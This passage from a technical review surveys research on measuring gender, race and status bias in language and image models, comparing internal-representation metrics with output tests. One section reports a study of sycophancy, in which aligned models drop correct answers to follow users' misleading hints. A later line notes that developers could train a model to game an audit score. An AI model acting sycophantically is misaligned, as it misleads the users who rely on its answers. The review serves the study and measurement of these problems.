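The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that use "black" and "white" to refer to race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.4 percent. Explicit bias, which was still 61.1 percent in the aligned 8B model, fell to 11.5 percent when they trained only the early layers. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5 percent, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8 percent of the time.

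Fine-tuning tests the explanation less precisely than inserting activations does. The training examples include statements about unequal treatment at work, such as differences in how employers enforce ethics policies. The model learns from them that race is relevant, but it also learns to write about discrimination, and either change could make it less likely to pair "black" with "grenade".

These results show that a model can produce more biased outputs when it encodes less information about a group. This is consistent with the guarantee that outputs cannot depend on a group if the representations contain no information about it, because the aligned model still distinguishes "black" from "white" and links "black" with negative words. But it seems to lack the information that these words may refer to people, which could lead it to avoid the association.

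The implicit test may not measure racial bias. If the model represents "black" only as a colour, linking it with "grenade" may reflect the colour's negative meanings. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. By that standard, the result is harmful even if the model does not represent race. But it doesn't show that the model would treat people worse when it recognises them as Black, and the aligned 70B model's score of 38.5 percent with names suggests the opposite for this task.

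### Female associations in image models

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji studied another kind of ambiguous input, images of a worker whose gender is not visible, in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations and gave them to four aligned models that can read both images and text. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe an image. The researchers then asked the models to guess whether each worker was male or female.

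They also measured gender associations inside the models. A model divides an image into small patches and computes activations for each. The researchers converted these activations into the same space as the model's word representations and found the 20 closest words in a list of gendered terms, such as "mother" and "brother". A patch scores −1 if all 20 are male and +1 if all are female. An image's score is the average score of the 5 percent of patches with the strongest associations. When they shuffled the gender labels of the words, the signal fell by 98 percent.

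| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses across the four models | Association in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% | Female |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |

The middle layers associated florists and hairdressers more with "female", but the models usually answered "male". The female association grew through the early layers, peaked around the middle or somewhat later, and fell sharply before the output. Male associations remained strong throughout. The researchers found no occupation with the reverse pattern, a male association inside the models and mostly "female" answers.

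To find out whether alignment caused the drop in the later layers, they repeated the measurement on the base version of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using 25 images per occupation. The base model also associated nurses and florists with women in its middle layers, and the association again fell towards the output, though less sharply than in the aligned version. This suggests that pretraining creates the pattern and alignment strengthens it.

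The evidence comes from only one pair of models, and because the researchers did not report the base model's guesses, it doesn't show whether the sharper drop made the aligned model answer "male" more often. The drop also seems specific to images. When the researchers gave the aligned model only the names of female-stereotyped occupations, the female association grew stronger closer to the output.

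These associations could affect systems that use a model's representations directly, such as image search. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues matched ambiguous images of florists and preschool teachers to the most similar images in a small set of visible women and men. About 70 to 80 percent of the closest matches showed women, even though the models often guessed "male" for the same occupations. But the reference images of women mostly showed indoor service settings and those of men showed outdoor physical work, so the matches may partly reflect the setting.

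### When alignment strengthens a representation

Alignment can also add to what a model encodes. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". The biases these cues produce are not social, but the study compares models before and after alignment more carefully than most research on gender and race does. It covers five pairs of base and aligned models and gives both versions identical prompts.

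Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues. For example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one only 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the aligned version. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose base version followed the cues more often than its aligned version.

The researchers then tested whether the base models encoded the cues without acting on them. They labelled each prompt by whether the aligned model had yielded to the cue, and trained a probe to predict this label from the base model's activations. A probe could succeed by detecting which questions are harder, so they also tested it on the same questions without the cues.

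The results below exclude Qwen. They show how often a probe correctly identifies which of two prompts made the aligned model give way, so 0.50 is chance.

| Cue | Aligned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models encoded an explicit suggestion fairly clearly but showed little sign of the other cues. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment makes these signals three to five times stronger. However, that estimate divides the aligned models' improvement over random guessing by the base models' improvement over prompts without cues, so the two improvements are measured from different baselines. The probes also predicted another model's mistakes from the base model's activations, which is harder than predicting a model's own mistakes. The difference in the table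 is still large, particularly for cues other than suggestions.

The researchers also traced much of the change in OLMo-2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, to supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent, and a probe was already almost as accurate as one on the final model. Comparisons between released base and aligned models could not have shown which stage was responsible.

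Training a model to pay closer attention to what users write could make it represent more of the information in a prompt, including information about gender or race. A stronger internal signal for gender or race after alignment is therefore not necessarily a stereotype left over from pretraining.

### Why the studies disagree

The measurements differ in three ways that could each change the result.

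| Study | What it measured | Layer | Gender or race in the input | Aligned compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nizhnichenkov and colleagues | Similarity between gender words and occupations | Last | Stated | Mostly more balanced |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether "black" and "white" refer to race or colour | Average of all layers | Ambiguous | Weaker signal for race |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Similarity between parts of an image and gender words | Every layer | Not visible | Same pattern, with a sharper late drop |

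A study that examines only a model's last layer could underestimate or miss an association that remains in earlier layers. The image models clearly associated florists with women in the middle layers, but much less so, or even with men, in the last layer. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues examined only the last layer, so their more balanced results for Llama-2-Chat may not apply to earlier ones. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiments, the effect of race also varied by layer. Steering changed Gemma's decisions only in layers 18 to 24, and the model suppressed the signal at layer 48, just before the output.

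The same model can give opposite results depending on how clear the input is. The aligned Llama 3 8B had a race-blind score of 0.188 for the ambiguous words "black" and "white" and −0.345 for names. An experiment that used only names would have found that alignment strengthens the representation of race, and one that used only the ambiguous words would have found the opposite. WinoDec states each person's gender, so it can't show whether Llama-2-Chat behaves differently when gender is unclear.

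What counts as bias also differs between studies. A smaller distance between male and female words in Llama-2 is an improvement if the original distance reflected a stereotype, but the weaker signal for race in Llama 3 is a loss of information, and restoring it made the outputs less biased. If researchers report only that a signal fell, readers can't tell whether the change was an improvement or a loss of information.

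The studies also use different models, and most comparisons cover only one pair of models, so some of the disagreement may come from how each developer trained its model. A more informative experiment would apply one measure to every layer of a model such as OLMo 3 after each training stage, using the same prompts each time and measuring the outputs as well. None of these studies on gender and race does all of this.

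## Correlation studies and the choice of a bias metric

Many intrinsic metrics need only the model and lists of words or sentences, so they would be an easy substitute for output tests if they reliably predicted extrinsic bias. Several research groups have therefore measured both kinds of bias in many models and calculated the correlation between them.

The first large studies found no reliable correlation. Later studies found strong correlations in some cases, mostly when both metrics measured the same bias using nearly the same words.

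### Word embeddings with more or less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested WEAT across hundreds of trained models. They made two common kinds of fixed word embeddings, word2vec and fastText, more or less biased in two ways. One was to change the training text. Removing stereotyped sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" reduced bias, and removing sentences that go against stereotypes increased it. The other was to change the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper", or the reverse.

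For each version, the researchers calculated WEAT, froze the embeddings and trained a system that used them. Some systems resolved coreference in English, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers measured bias in the outputs as gaps in precision and recall, for instance between hate speech aimed at women and at men.

WEAT did not correlate consistently with output bias across the experiments. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderately positive for word2vec, but there was none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. When output bias was measured by recall, the correlation was moderately positive if the researchers had changed the finished embeddings and moderately negative if they had changed the training text. The only positive correlation in Spanish appeared in a small subset of the results on migrants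 and was probably noise.

One reason for the difference may be that fastText builds a word's embedding partly from fragments of the word, so changing one word's embedding can affect others that share its fragments. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relationship to be even less predictable in larger models, which also split words into pieces.

### Correlations across 19 pretrained models

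Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, extended the question to 19 models with context-dependent representations, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used three metrics that they call intrinsic:

- **CEAT**, which compares representations.
- **ILPS**, which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy" in "The [group] is ___".
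- **StereoSet**, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and opposite sentences.

Only CEAT examines representations directly, and the other two are closer to output measures.

The researchers compared these metrics with false positive rates in toxicity and hate speech detection, and with the toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes in text the models generated. For each metric, they scored every group and calculated the variance of those scores. A positive correlation would mean that models with larger differences between groups on one metric also had larger differences on the other.

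CEAT and ILPS gave 24 correlations with toxicity and sentiment measures across gender, race and religion. Only 11 were positive, and the values ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. None of StereoSet's correlations with stereotypes in generated text was statistically significant.

This design could miss a real relationship. Only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Variance also has no direction, so a model that writes more toxic text about women can have the same variance as one that writes more toxic text about men. Finally, the 19 models differed in size, design and training data, any of which could affect one metric without affecting the other.

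### Matching the words and the bias

The correlations may also be weak because the metrics measured different stereotypes. One WEAT test measures the association of gender with mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias measures its association with occupations, so a model could have one stereotype without the other.

Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic words and 20 words typical of harmless comments. The table shows how CEAT's correlation with each output measure changed.

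| Output measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in toxicity detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False positives in hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and the ninth stayed the same. The correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as one would expect from a metric that now focuses on toxicity. Most of the new correlations were still too weak to be significant.

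In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) revisited the earlier experiments on word2vec and fastText. They took WEAT's words from the test data. For WinoBias, these were its occupations and "he", "him", "she" and "her". They calculated rank correlations over 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

| Output bias | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with its standard words |
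|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution, stereotyped and opposite sentences | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech aimed at women and men | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection in white and African American English | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The choice of words mattered a lot for coreference resolution and very little for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias resembles WEAT because both depend on how strongly a gendered word is linked to an occupation. A hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, and a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech.

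The high correlations for coreference may also be partly due to how the researchers altered the embeddings. Before measuring bias with a set of words, they used an expanded version of the same set to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched experiment, this meant moving the pronouns and occupations that the coreference test uses. In the other experiment, they moved words about subjects such as mathematics and family, which may have changed coreference bias much less. The results show that WEAT can track a bias that someone deliberately strengthens or weakens, but they don't isolate the effect of measuring with better words.

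Even a correlation of 0.9 does not make the two metrics interchangeable. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. WEAT could rank the embeddings by bias, but a score of zero did not mean equal treatment.

Intrinsic metrics also conflict with one another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that changing the sentence templates or the way embeddings were extracted often produced incompatible results. It recommends combining tests on real tasks with several intrinsic metrics that don't use embeddings directly.

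### Compression on a different dataset

Compression performed better than CEAT in the experiments on debiased RoBERTa models, but it too depends on the text used to compute it. In those experiments, the researchers computed compression and output bias on the same biographies. Orgad and Belinkov kept the output results but recomputed compression on WinoBias sentences.

| Output bias in occupation prediction | R², compression on biographies | R², compression on WinoBias |
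|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.567 | 0.025 |
| Sum of TPR gaps | 0.449 | 0.002 |
| TPR correlation | 0.304 | 0.022 |

On WinoBias, the relationship almost disappeared, with compression accounting for at most 3 percent of the variation in any of the nine output measures. The figures for the biographies match the earlier results obtained after retraining the head, so even the stronger relationship there was between compression and bias that returned on retraining.

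The new dataset probably changed the property being probed as well as the text, from a person's gender to a profession's stereotypical gender. Training a model to recognise occupations from biographies could change how it encodes one of these but not the other. Orgad and Belinkov conclude that the probing data should closely resemble the task.

### How the test set can reverse an output metric

Some output metrics have a similar weakness because they depend on the mix of people in the test data. Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier on the original biographies and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

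On the original test set, the correlation between an occupation's precision gap and its share of women was 0.71. On the balanced sets, it was −0.80 with oversampling and −0.89 with subsampling. The same kind of model therefore appeared to favour women in female-dominated occupations on the original set, but men in those occupations on the balanced sets. The TPR correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

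An invented example shows why. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of female nurses and 70 percent of male nurses. It also wrongly labels 2 percent of women and 0.5 percent of men in other occupations as nurses. The test set contains 5,000 women and 5,000 men in those other occupations.

| Test set | Nurses (women, men) | Nurses found (women, men) | Others labelled as nurses (women, men) | Precision, women | Precision, men |
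|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900, 100 | 810, 70 | 100, 25 | 89% | 74% |
| Balanced | 100, 100 | 90, 70 | 100, 25 | 47% | 74% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both tests. But the balanced set contains far fewer female nurses, so the 100 women wrongly labelled as nurses make up a much larger share of all the women the classifier labels as nurses. The precision gap changes from +15 to −26 percentage points, while the TPR gap stays at +20.

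Changing the test set can make a model look better on one metric and worse on another. In the experiment on biographies, subsampling the test set lowered the separation score from 2.27 to 0.35 but raised sufficiency from 1.94 to 9.15. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which make comparisons between models less dependent on the data. But an employer also needs to know how precise the system is for its own applicants, who may be far from evenly split by gender.

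Bias measured in generated text depends on the settings used to generate it. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five sentence openings about Islam, 100 times each, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative continuations from 4.6 to 15.6 percent.

### Correlations within one model

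*Bias after Prompting* reports much higher correlations than the earlier studies, but it compares different things. The researchers gave WinoBias sentences to Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The models had to decide which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated

selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

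They first compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples in the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model.

The paper calls the first score intrinsic, but it comes from the words a model predicts. The result therefore shows that two output measures agree, and both use the same formula and almost the same sentences. It doesn't show that a metric of a model's representations would predict the model's answers.

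The correlations also compare occupations within one model, whereas the earlier studies compared different models. These within-model correlations show that occupations that lean male or female still do after prompting, but not how large the lean is. In the larger Llama model, for example, average selection bias fell from 21.96 to 9.88 percent with a multiple-choice prompt without examples, but the correlation was still 0.94.

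Prompts designed to reduce bias sometimes changed the pattern. One method replaced words with neutral placeholders before asking the original question. In the smaller Llama, this reduced selection bias on ambiguous sentences from 48.69 to 8.50 percent and the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. On a question-answering test of other biases, correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

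### Status associations and decisions

A model may have learned a stereotype without using it in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with wealthy families, and collected 8,256 responses from eight models.

In the association test, the models saw only a surname and divided 100 probability points among universities of different prestige and among types of school. In the decision test, they scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The same application appeared with an elite surname and with a common one.

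| Model | Extra points for high status, elite surnames | Effect of elite surname on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 |

Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones. But in five models, the effect of surnames on decisions passed a test of practical equivalence, which required it to lie within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. The other three gave less certain results. The correlation between association and decision bias was 0.201 across the eight models (p = 0.633) and 0.065 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair (p = 0.565).

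Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, since a correlation of 0.201 in a sample that small is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision bias effects were also close to zero in nearly every model, which left little to predict. The study better supports the simpler conclusion that a strong association can exist alongside nearly equal treatment.

Both measurements come from outputs, so the study does not test intrinsic metrics directly. Its decision tasks were also highly structured, with explicit evidence about each applicant. A variant without explicit weights for that evidence showed no reliable advantage for elite surnames either, but less structured tasks could give different results.

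### The case for measuring outputs first

Output metrics have a clearer link to harm than WEAT does. Yet Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on debiasing and found that about a third reported only intrinsic metrics.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also argue that anyone who wants to rely on WEAT must first find the words, embeddings and task for which it predicts output bias. That requires measuring output bias, so using WEAT may save little work. Katô and Miyao's results support this argument, because matching the words worked for one task and failed for another, and nobody could have known which without testing the systems.

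### The case for measuring both

Output tests cover only the tasks and prompts that someone thought to include. For example, they did not show that most of the bias would return to the subsampled RoBERTa models after retraining.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give a more recent example. They found a direction in the activations of three chat models that separates statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", from statements by beginners. They then asked the models professional questions and added a sentence about the user's gender, race or income.

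These details changed how far the activations lay towards the expert end. For example, Gemma-2-2B's activations lay further towards it for users who described themselves as White or Black than for those who described themselves as Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the answers varied much less with gender and race, although it did vary with income. In a separate hiring task, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

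Steering Gemma-2-2B towards the expert end of the direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the differences between groups are large enough to matter in ordinary use. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often lay further towards the expert end than accepted ones, so the direction is not a simple measure of the model's estimate of a candidate's competence.

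Given these results, it makes sense to use output metrics to establish whether a system treats people unequally now, and intrinsic metrics to help identify information that could cause unequal treatment after the prompt, task or head changes.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

| Purpose | Metric to lead with | Check to add | Inference to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging harm in one deployed task | Gaps in the errors that cause the harm, on data like that of real users | Other output metrics and a balanced test set | "The intrinsic score is low, so the system is fair" |
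| Reusing an encoder or its embeddings | Output bias after training on the new task | Compression on text from the new task | "It was fair on the old task, so it will be fair on this one" |
| Comparing debiasing methods | Output bias before and after retraining the head on the original data | Compression on the same text for every model, with several seeds | "The method with the fairest outputs removed the most encoded bias" |
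| Auditing without task data | Change in associations from a reference model | A small output test and a check that the audit could detect bias | "The audit found nothing, so the model is unbiased" |

The right output metric for a deployed system depends on the harm it could cause. For recruitment, the TPR gap is a natural first choice. Hate speech detection requires measuring both false positives, which censor harmless posts, and false negatives, which leave abuse online. An intrinsic metric can help explain a gap in the system's outputs, but it should not be used to dismiss that gap.

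An intrinsic score for a reused encoder stays valid only while the encoder is frozen, so developers need to probe the encoder again after fine-tuning. They should also be cautious with public embeddings, because the next task may use associations that the supplier's word lists did not cover.

A comparison of debiasing methods needs the retraining test and more than one output metric. Compression can then help explain the differences between methods, with ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline.

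### Auditing a model without task data

An auditor may have a model but no labelled examples of how people will use it. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, propose measuring how a model's associations have changed since an earlier version. Fine-tuning can reshape the whole representation space, so the method does not compare the two models' raw representations. It has four steps:

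1. Describe each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, which gives 1,000 numbers that have the same meaning in both models.
2. Measure the average distance from sentences about a group to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", and to negative ones, such as "This person is unreliable".
3. Subtract the distance to the positive sentences from the distance to the negative ones.
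4. Subtract the reference model's result from the new model's.

Suppose a group's distances to the negative and positive sentences are 3.0 and 2.5 in the reference model, and 2.8 and 2.7 in the new one. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the shift is −0.4, which means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma that ranged from safe to deliberately harmful. The shift correlated significantly with changes in output bias in 15 of 18 settings, and the strongest correlation was −0.84. Two of the three exceptions involved Gemma. An audit took about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the output tests.

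These correlations may partly reflect a general effect of harmful training. The method scores each group separately, so a model that became equally hostile to every group would still count as more biased. A measure of how far the representations had moved, regardless of direction, also detected the more biased versions of Llama fairly well. It scored 0.864 on one benchmark, compared with 0.964 for the new method and 0.5 for chance.

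The method also needs a suitable reference model. If the reference was already biased and fine-tuning left that bias unchanged, the shift would be zero. Jeliński and colleagues warn that developers could train a model to keep the shift small without making its outputs fairer.

An auditor who uses a probe should also check that the test includes enough texts. Hai and Li give a formula for how much a probe's score varies by chance. With 50 texts about women and 50 about men, a score must reach about 0.595 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. If only 10 percent of the texts contain a clue to gender, even a probe that detects every clue will average 0.595, so the auditor would miss the information about half the time. With 1,000 texts, the threshold falls to about 0.53, and the auditor would almost always detect the information.
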